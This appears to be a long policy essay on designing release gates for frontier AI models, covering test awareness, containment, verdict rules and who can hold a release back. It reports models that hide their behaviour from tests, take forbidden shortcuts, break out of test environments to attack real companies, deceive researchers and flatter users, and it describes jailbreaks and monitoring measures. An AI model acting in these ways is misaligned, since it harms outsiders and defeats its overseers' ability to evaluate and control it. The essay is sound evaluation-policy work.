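Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, has spread quickly. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn recalls an early model that mentioned a possible test in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. Later, some of the alignment training that Apollo and OpenAI tried on o3 at least doubled its awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them.

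Models spend much of their training in simulated tasks with automatic grading, which helps to explain this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview began to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the behavior.

Knowing that it is being evaluated doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests for agents with similar decisions in real use. The tests put warnings, restrictions or obstacles in an agent's way during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant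 difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

In an independent experiment, a model looked better in a test than it probably was. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When a line at the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. peralice calls these results, which came from a few days' work, very tentative.

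The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because peralice's line disclosed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured, and Hsu and Arnesen found that knowing the purpose is what matters. Evaluators should therefore test whether revealing the purpose changes the result. Fifty runs with such a line and fifty without would very probably detect a shift as large as Fable 5.2's, but detecting one as small as Fable 5.1's would take about 2,400 of each. If the two rates differ clearly, the gate should use the worse one, and evaluators should note in the report that behaviour in real use might be worse still.

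### Models that recognise the tester

A model's behaviour may also depend on who is asking. In August 2026, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The models predicted their own behaviour in dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline harmful requests.

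The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said, and 1.5 points less confident that they would solve the problems. They gave grades 0.11 points lower out of ten, and refused about as often as with anyone else.

A few individuals made a much larger difference. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude showed suspicion 7.3 points less often than for an ordinary user and gave substantial help 8.1 points more often. For the linguist Emily Bender, it showed suspicion 14 points more often and gave substantial help 13 points less often. The pattern was different in a full repeat of the experiment on GLM-5.2, where Askell ranked only 45th by size of effect and no individual significantly changed how suspicious the model was.

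Evaluators can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal that the user's identity affected its behaviour. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning records, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, even though their behaviour still shifted.

If a shift as large as Bender's carried over to safeguard tests, it could reverse a verdict. An attack that worked on 55% of an ordinary user's requests would appear to work on 42% of the evaluator's, and the model would pass clause 3 when it should fail. Evaluators often have accounts in the name of a known testing organisation, so they should repeat about a hundred requests from an ordinary account. That is too few to detect the small average effect, but enough for a good chance of noticing a large one.

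### Real use, realistic tests, or the model's internals

Two evaluators quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* disagree about how to learn what a model does outside tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors can't trust test environments alone and must sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is unconvinced by random samples of real use because they don't let evaluators anticipate new problems.

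Before releasing a model, developers can draw on people's conversations with older ones. OpenAI tried this with a method called Deployment Simulation, using about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow it to use their data. The conversations had no account identifiers and came from people with ordinary purposes, so they contain few clues a model could use to recognize a test. But the method can miss very rare harms. If one conversation in a million led to a dangerous answer, a sample of 1.3 million would have a 27% chance of containing none. Old conversations also can't show how people will use a new ability, which supports Steinhardt's objection.

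Realistic tests can cover dangers that haven't happened yet, but they are hard to build. Anthropic's automated auditor writes the messages from simulated people, and a model may notice that another AI wrote them. In every run of the hacking simulation where the model took a severely harmful action, it had correctly concluded that something in the environment was fake, so Anthropic can't be sure how the same model would act in a real network.

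Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test or is concealing something. Anthropic did this after the 2026 incidents and found only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements sometimes differed from its internal state. The work requires deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. Such evidence can add a reason for concern, but for now it is too uncertain to justify clearing a model.

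Realistic tests are the best starting point for a fast gate because a release decision depends on dangers that rarely appear in ordinary conversations. Evaluators can then borrow a technique from Anthropic, which changed the evidence in finished transcripts and reran models from a chosen point. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A team can try this on its ten most worrying transcripts in an afternoon.

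### Harm caused by testing

Making a test more realistic can make it dangerous. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Nine days later, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident that the review had missed.

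All four happened in exercises from the same outside partner, Irregular. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
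| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after its intended target became unreachable | Raised the possibility only briefly. It also tried repeatedly to abort the task |

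In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the actions and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when researchers reran it from earlier points.

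These incidents are also a case of misleading passes, because Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built such a test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Those rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the test used an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour.

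The AI Security Institute's own July incident had a different cause, since the institute had opened the internet connection on purpose. It counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, but the agent also broke the rules in runs where it had what it needed. One agent left public messages with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. The institute found no resulting harm, partly because a volunteer had refused the malicious code.

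### Containment checks before the first run

Anthropic now asks outside testers to take precautions whenever they run models with reduced cyber safeguards. The list below combines its rules with lessons from the incidents. Testers should do most of the work in the rehearsal, before the new model arrives, but they should repeat the connection check before every evaluation.

1. Block every outside connection except the one to the model, and keep access keys outside the test environment. If a test needs the internet, first show that the team can detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted targets.
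2. Ask the model to inspect the environment for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Do this under close supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second sealed environment.
3. Solve the task by the intended route, and confirm that the target is running. Agents with an impossible task are more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.
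4. State the permitted targets and actions in every prompt. Write the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet may be false.
5. Check that no real organisation uses the invented company names and web addresses, and that nobody could register the invented software packages.
6. Run a live monitor that knows the limits, can stop a run and alerts a person. Test the monitor too, because a model's stated reasons can mislead it.
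7. Give the model a way to end the task, and decide who will contact outsiders if something goes wrong.

The fourth check creates a problem for behaviour tests, because the model learns from a list of permitted targets that it is in an exercise. This matters little in a capability test, but it can spoil a test of whether a model respects unstated limits. Evaluators should run tests of unstated limits using simulated tools with no connection to real systems.

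### Checklist for a suspicious pass

| Sign | Likely cause | Quick check | What to write if there is no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score still rises with more tokens | Testers stopped too early | Double the limit on the most successful runs | "This result holds up to the stated token limit. A longer run might get further." |
| The score changes greatly with the wording, or falls well below the previous model's | Weak prompts, a broken tool or a model that is holding back | Have a second tester write new prompts and try the best earlier tools | "One tester wrote all the prompts. Treat the score as a lower limit." |
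| The developer changed the model, instructions or filters after testing began | The released version differs from the tested one | Compare hashes, then rerun the tests closest to a pass mark | "These findings apply only to the version named here." |
| New variations of an attack work much better than old ones | The model learned the test | Try 100 new variations | "We used only known attacks, which the developer may have trained against." |
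| Both models score close to 0% or 100% | The test cannot separate them | Use a harder test, or run a model known to behave badly | "This test could not compare the models. The clause is unproven." |
| The model behaves better when the prompt reveals what the test measures | Evaluation awareness | Run 50 trials with that line and 50 without | "We did not measure the effect of test awareness. Behaviour in real use may be worse." |
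| Results depend on whose account sends the request | The model recognises the tester | Repeat 100 requests from an ordinary account | "All requests came from accounts that identified the evaluator." |
| The model behaves perfectly, but only in one kind of situation | Narrow coverage | Add a simulated task with no permitted solution | "We tested one situation and cannot say how the model behaves in others." |
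| The target is unreachable, or unexpected data leaves the system | A faulty or leaking test environment | Stop every run and check the connections | "We stopped this test for safety reasons. The domain is not assessed." |

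## Reaching a verdict before the deadline

On day 10 the evaluators deliver their findings, and the people running the gate have to turn mixed results into one decision. Published standards give them little help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists deployment decisions among the field's open problems and notes that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models. The gate needs its own written rule for turning results into a verdict, and like the bar, that rule has to exist before testing starts.

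### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | When the gate gives it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The model meets every clause its release depends on | The developer may release the version that evaluators tested |
| Clear with conditions | No such clause has failed, but at least one is unproven or only narrowly met, and a condition can limit the harm | The developer releases the model within limits, until an expiry date |
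| Hold | The model fails such a clause, or no condition could limit the harm | The developer fixes the fault or supplies the missing evidence |
| Not assessed | Evaluators had no usable test of a clause | The affected version or function stays off until someone tests it |

A hosted model can fail clause 1 or 2 of the sample bar and still be released, because the decision then depends on its safeguards. A clause is unproven if evaluators tested it but their evidence was insufficient.

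Developers sometimes hold models back. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

Evaluators who run out of time, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, need an answer other than yes or no. If they leave a domain out of the report, readers can't tell whether they found no problem there or never looked. Even then, the launch announcement can still mention that outside experts tested the model. The verdict should instead list the domain on its own line as "not assessed", with the reason and the name of whoever caused the gap.

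An unassessed clause also has to delay the release. Otherwise, a developer that suspects its model will do badly in biology would do best to hand over the unprotected version on day 9. The rule in the table removes that incentive. If the missing test concerns a web browser, the developer can launch without the browser, but if it concerns the model's knowledge of biology, which is much harder to switch off, the whole model usually has to wait.

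### When time runs out

Even a well-prepared team will sometimes reach the deadline with a clause unresolved. The gate can then release the model, hold it, or allow more time for evaluation. The outcome people expect will affect how they behave from the first day.

If the gate releases the model by default at the deadline, delay helps the developer. Giving testers access four days late removes 40% of a ten-day window without moving the launch date. The testers know that only a proven failure can stop the launch, so they will look for a quick, dramatic one in the easiest domain and neglect the slow work of checking whether a safeguard holds. Some may recommend a hold on thin evidence to get more time.

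If the gate holds models by default, the developer has a strong reason to give testers access early and answer their questions the same day, but the testers have less reason to hurry. An evaluator with a long queue can delay a harmless model for weeks without consequences for itself, and the developer may start looking for a less demanding evaluator.

An automatic extension keeps the outcome from depending on a broken tool or a sick specialist. Without a limit, the extension can become an indefinite hold that nobody has signed off on. Setting a limit still leaves the gate's designers to decide what happens when it runs out. If the model is then released by default, the developer can avoid a verdict by stalling for fifteen days instead of ten.

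The final default should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false hold, a release is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is below the bar is under about 1%. A major release with a 5% chance of being below the bar on the open clause is well over that limit, so the gate should hold such releases by default. A minor update to a hosted model may have only a 0.5% chance, judging by the record of earlier updates, so the gate can release it with conditions.

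The sample gate could use these rules:

1. The clock starts when every tester can use every agreed version. It stops on any day when the developer withdraws access or owes the testers an answer.
2. If a clause is still open on the due date, the window grows once, by half its original length.
3. After that, the gate holds any release in the full or extended tier. A light-tier update to a hosted model may go to a limited group of users.
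4. Within ten working days of a default hold, a named person publishes the reason for it. If the evaluators caused the delay, the gate brings in a second team.

### Fixed waiting periods

All these defaults assume a gate that opens when a model meets the gate's criteria. With a fixed waiting period, the developer may use the model after a set number of days, whatever the tests found.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) works out such a rule for internal deployment. The developer saves a checkpoint and files its hash, or fingerprint, with an auditor. For the next 10 calendar days, the developer may continue training from that checkpoint but may otherwise use it only for safety testing. Lawmakers could later raise the wait to as much as 90 days, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or groups of agents, take longer to find.

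The rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum capability level are exempt. A developer that wrongly treats a model as exempt would face a penalty, which Wang does not specify. In an emergency, the auditor can let the developer use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident, such as a model that is already causing damage. A legislature or standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

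METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that a model can be misused, misbehave or be stolen before anyone outside the company has access. That is why Wang's rule covers internal use. A release gate could apply the same rule to launches.

The rule is simple, and most of it is hard to game. The auditor needs only a date and a fingerprint, and nobody has to argue about how much help to a novice is too much. A developer can't file an early checkpoint and swap in a better one later, because the fingerprints wouldn't match. It also gains nothing by rushing the tests. The rule requires judgement only to decide whether a model is "substantially more capable".

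*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives a further reason to prefer fixed delays. Westover criticises requiring a company to convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, arguing that nobody knows how to make that case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to approve, and might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. The requirement also discourages developers from running tests in which a model might misbehave. As a stopgap, Westover suggests banning the use of any model less than six months old for AI research.

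These are good reasons not to let auditors improvise, but weaker reasons to reject a bar that states in advance which results would fail the model. Such a bar covers only what testers can measure, so Westover's objection still applies to the questions the sample bar leaves out, such as whether the model would covertly pursue its own goals.

The main weakness of a fixed wait is that the time can pass without useful testing. The auditor's record would look the same whether the developer ran 10,000 tests or none. Ten calendar days contain only six to eight working days, well short of the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate. Once the wait is over, the rule does not stop a developer from using a model that did badly in tests.

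A long wait can also discourage repairs. Suppose a developer finds a flaw on day 80 of 90. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the hash, so under a literal reading the repaired model would have to wait another 90 days, while the flawed one could be released in ten. Wang suggests that the wait could instead start from an earlier checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar". This would solve the problem, but someone would have to judge similarity.

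The delay itself may not achieve much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait before internal research use delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Sixty days is the low end of the range Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. During the wait, researchers in the model keep using the best AI they have already deployed, which is only slightly weaker. If that is right, the benefit of a wait depends largely on what testers do during it.

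For major releases, a gate can combine the two approaches by requiring at least ten working days of outside access and requiring the model to meet the criteria. The launch would then have to wait the full ten days even if testing finished in four, and waiting alone wouldn't be enough to clear the model.

Delaying only the public release also has a downside, because the company can keep using the model internally. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had used internally for four months without releasing it to the public. The essay accepts that such delays probably reduce misuse in the short term. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reports a proposal by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that developers wait a set period after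 a model's public release before using it to train its successor. Patel reasons that a developer that doesn't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it to build the next one. The drawback is that developers would press the release gate even harder for quick clearance.

### Conditions for a limited release

Releasing a model with conditions is useful when the evidence is uncertain and the developer can still withdraw it. A model that has clearly failed shouldn't be released, even with conditions.

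| Condition | What it reduces | With downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Selected users first | The number of strangers who can misuse the model, and the size of any recall | Works only until someone passes on a copy |
| Rate limits | Repeated attempts to find a jailbreak, and misuse on a large scale | Cannot work, because users run the model themselves |
| Disabled functions | Harm that depends on a particular tool or on long unattended work | Cannot work for tools, because users can add their own |
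| Extra monitoring | The time between the first misuse and the response | Cannot work, because the developer doesn't see the requests |
| Expiry date | The time a mistaken verdict stays in force | Cannot work, because copies keep running |

Anthropic has used the first condition repeatedly. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had strictly limited distribution from April 2026. In June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same split for the 5.1 versions in September.

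A limited release can also reveal rare problems. Suppose a model does something harmful in one session out of 10,000. Three hundred test runs would have a 3% chance of showing it, while 1,000 users with 30 sessions each would have a 95% chance. Somebody still has to notice the harm, though. Vetted users are also not typical, so a month without attacks from security professionals is weak evidence about what the public will try.

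Rate limits mainly stop people who are still searching for an attack that works. An attacker with a 2.9% chance per attempt will probably succeed within fifty attempts, but has only a 14% chance in five. The developer also has to check identities, or an attacker can get around the limit by opening ten accounts. Identity checks also let the developer limit a customer's access without refusing service. Under METR's sample policy, for example, the developer may send hacking requests from unverified customers to a weaker model.

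An expiry date is useful only if access shrinks when the date passes. If the model stays fully available until someone objects, the developer has no reason to supply new evidence.

These conditions offer little protection once people can download the weights, so a gate should either clear an open-weight release outright or hold it. The developer can first offer the model from its own servers, then publish the weights after the evaluators have seen how people use it.

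### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice is called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

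The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy either. OpenAI had to choose between the positive results and the testers' doubts, and it launched the update.

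The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began fully rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and announced changes to its launch rules:

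- Problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality can now block a launch. OpenAI committed to acting on approximate measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates, and will explain the known limitations of incremental ones.

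Under the verdict rules above, sycophancy would have been marked "not assessed", and good scores in other areas couldn't have made up for that. But a gate can't hold every model that makes somebody uneasy, because experienced testers probably have vague doubts about many models that turn out fine.

A better rule is to give the doubtful tester a day to test the doubt. The tester writes 50 prompts in which a user is angry or mistaken, and both the old and new versions answer them. Colleagues then pick the more flattering answer in each pair without knowing which version wrote it. If the versions were equally sycophantic, there would be less than a 1% chance of the new one being picked in 35 or more of the 50 pairs. If there isn't time for this, the developer can release the new version to a small group of users first and assign someone to look for the suspected problem. OpenAI tried the update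 on a small group, but its ratings and usage figures weren't detailed enough to show sycophancy.

### Reopening a decision

The gate should reopen a decision when any of these things happens:

- Someone demonstrates an attack or ability that would have changed the result of a clause.
- The model causes a serious incident, or nearly does, in public or inside the company.
- The developer changes the model, its tools or its filters.
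- A condition turns out not to work, or the developer breaks it.
- The verdict expires.

Company policies already contain some of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

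The case of Claude Fable 5 shows how badly reopening a release verdict can go without agreed rules. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

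The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned the next day.

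This account comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, although it says that government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, a quick comparison with them could have shown at the start that the jailbreak added little danger. Anthropic and several partners are now drafting a scale for rating new jailbreaks by how far they take the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort they take to use, and how easily other people can find them.

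The developer can use the answers to decide how quickly to respond. If a jailbreak scores high on all four, the developer should restrict the affected function within a day and investigate afterwards. If the jailbreak is narrow and adds little to what public tools already offer, evaluators can take a week to rerun the affected clause. The developer should also prove before launch that it can disable one function or suspend one group of users without shutting down the whole service. Any repair produces an untested version, so evaluators need to check again that it still answers harmless questions.

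A developer can reopen a hold in the same way, by bringing new evidence on the clause its model failed.

### A sample decision

The ten-day tests of the major hosted model produced these findings for the gate. The example is invented, and the figures for clauses 4 to 6 appear here for the first time.

| Clause | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Network attack without safeguards | Reached step seven | Failed |
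| 2. Help for novices without safeguards | 14 points ahead of the control group | Failed |
| 3. Known attacks, cyber | No attack worked on more than 12% of requests | Met |
| 3. Known attacks, biology | The strongest attack worked on 32 of 72 requests (44%) | Narrowly met |
| 4. Comparison with the reference model | Attacks succeeded 18% of the time against 20% for the reference in biology, and 5% against 6% in cyber | Met |
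| 5. Harmless questions | Answered 486 of 500 (97%) | Met |
| 6. Every public version | The chat app and programming interface met clauses 3 to 5 | Met |
| 6. Every public version | The developer added a version for a cloud partner on day 8 | Not assessed |

The written decision might read as follows.

> The model is cleared for release with conditions. This verdict applies only to the two versions that evaluators tested, with the hashes recorded on day 1, and expires 90 days after launch. The unprotected model can carry out most of a network attack and gives novices substantial help in the laboratory, so this release depends on its safeguards. They met the bar in both domains, but the margin in biology is small. With only 72 requests, the strongest attack's true success rate on similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 56%. The release has five conditions. (1) Only customers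 whose identity and purpose the developer has checked may receive detailed answers in biology, and the previous model answers everyone else's biology questions. (2) After five blocked biology requests in a week, an account loses access until a person has reviewed it. (3) The model may not work unattended for more than eight hours, because it took forbidden shortcuts in 3 of 20 long tests, each time after at least ten hours. (4) The cloud partner's version stays off until evaluators have tested it. (5) Before launch, evaluators repeat the harmless questions with these conditions in force. One of the four specialists would hold the model, because the strongest biology attack improved from 39% to 44% in one day of variations and had not levelled off. That specialist expects a patient attacker to pass 50% within a week. The other three agree that this could happen, but think that condition 1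 keeps most attackers away from the dangerous answers. They also note that the gate fixed the 50% limit before testing. If there is no new verdict after 90 days, the previous model takes over all biology questions and all tasks longer than one hour.

Condition 2 does little against the attack that the specialists found, because an attack that works on 44% of requests has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Its purpose is to slow down people who are still looking for an attack. Protection against the known attack therefore depends mostly on Condition 1, and the decision should be reopened if unverified users find a way around that condition.

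The decision also leaves some questions for testing after release. Each question has an owner, a due date and a result that would reopen the verdict.

| Open question | Who answers it, and when | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Can two more weeks of work push the biology attack past 50%? | The outside specialists, within 30 days | Success on more than half of a fresh set of requests |
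| Does the model take forbidden shortcuts in customers' tasks? | The developer, within 45 days, with evaluators checking a random sample | Any shortcut that harms an outsider |
| Does it behave worse when it doesn't recognise a test? | The evaluators, within 60 days | A clear rise in forbidden actions |
| Does it flatter users or encourage bad decisions? | The developer, within 30 days, using blind comparisons with the previous model | Judges clearly find it more sycophantic |

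If the developer misses a due date, it can't add new users until it has answered the question. If the evaluators miss one, the existing conditions stay in force and another team takes over.

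## Who can hold a release back

The sample decision keeps the cloud partner's version off until evaluators have tested it. If the developer switches it on anyway, the evaluators can complain, but they can't switch it off. Enforcing a verdict requires someone who can stop a launch and will do so even when the developer or the government would rather go ahead.

The developer, a government body or a government-licensed private auditor can hold back a release. One party can also run the tests while another decides whether to hold the release back.

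| Who holds the gate | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes to days | Knows the model best | Weak, because a hold costs it money | Complete, but it can change its own rules |
| Government body | Days in an emergency, much longer for routine decisions | Has secret intelligence but few specialists | Free of the developer's money but open to political pressure | Whatever the law allows |
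| Licensed private auditor | Days to months | Can pay for specialists | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Usually none of its own |
| Testers with a separate decider | A few days slower than one body | Comes from the testers | Stronger, because each can expose the other's mistakes | Whatever the law gives the decider |

### The developer

The developer can act fastest because it controls the computers. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

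OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before each move, and the review covers its safeguards as well as the model itself, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The requirements change along the way:

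- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sealed environments and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's own behaviour to prevent harm.
- Before staff use the model in their daily work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. The company regards this move as a large change in risk, since the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and source code.
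- Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and reviews the warnings that monitors raised during staff use. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

The review before staff use covers dangers that a release gate would catch too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues for an even earlier check: developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

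OpenAI has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

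The sample bar has no clause on deception or on exceeding a task, so a gate that could hold models only for failing a written clause might have cleared GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could act on its own judgement, and any gate should leave the developer free to hold a model for reasons the bar doesn't cover.

The same freedom let OpenAI launch the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Its Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outside evaluator has a vote. Outsiders also can't tell from one announced hold how many similar models were released. A developer's own hold is therefore a useful addition to an outside gate but a poor replacement for one.

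### Voluntary testing by the US government

The US government's main scheme is voluntary. *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which they and the government choose together. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

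An earlier draft would have made companies wait through a 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate their models. Trump rejected it on 21 May over concerns that it could weaken America's lead in AI, according to The Next Web.

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, which is close to the period described as appropriate in the EU's Code of Practice. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three and still take part.

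Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials finished the detailed framework by its August deadline and that its tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but is poor at hacking falls outside these tests. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether officials set the threshold sensibly or apply it equally to every company.

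Observers disagree about how binding a voluntary scheme will be. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly or if the review is too short. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thinks the review periods and partner lists could become requirements in practice. Both could happen, since companies that want government contracts may feel they have to take part and others can stay out.

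Voluntary access is also easy to lose. The administration asked American developers to withhold unreleased models from the British institute, though it has since dropped the request. This shows that an evaluator can be shut out for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order disclaimed any power of preclearance, a government directive took a released model off the market by leading Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive relied on export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive.

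Sexton writes that the officials who heard about Amazon's jailbreak had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. According to a Wall Street Journal headline cited in the memo, talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials triggered the crackdown.

The government's letter gave Anthropic no details of the concern, so the government's reasons are hard to judge. There was a case for acting quickly, because officials had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards of a model with advanced cyber abilities. They may not have known how much damage an attacker could do with the method. If missing a real danger is 100 times as bad as suspending a harmless model, a short suspension makes sense whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%. Officials could also reverse the suspension, as they did on 30 June.

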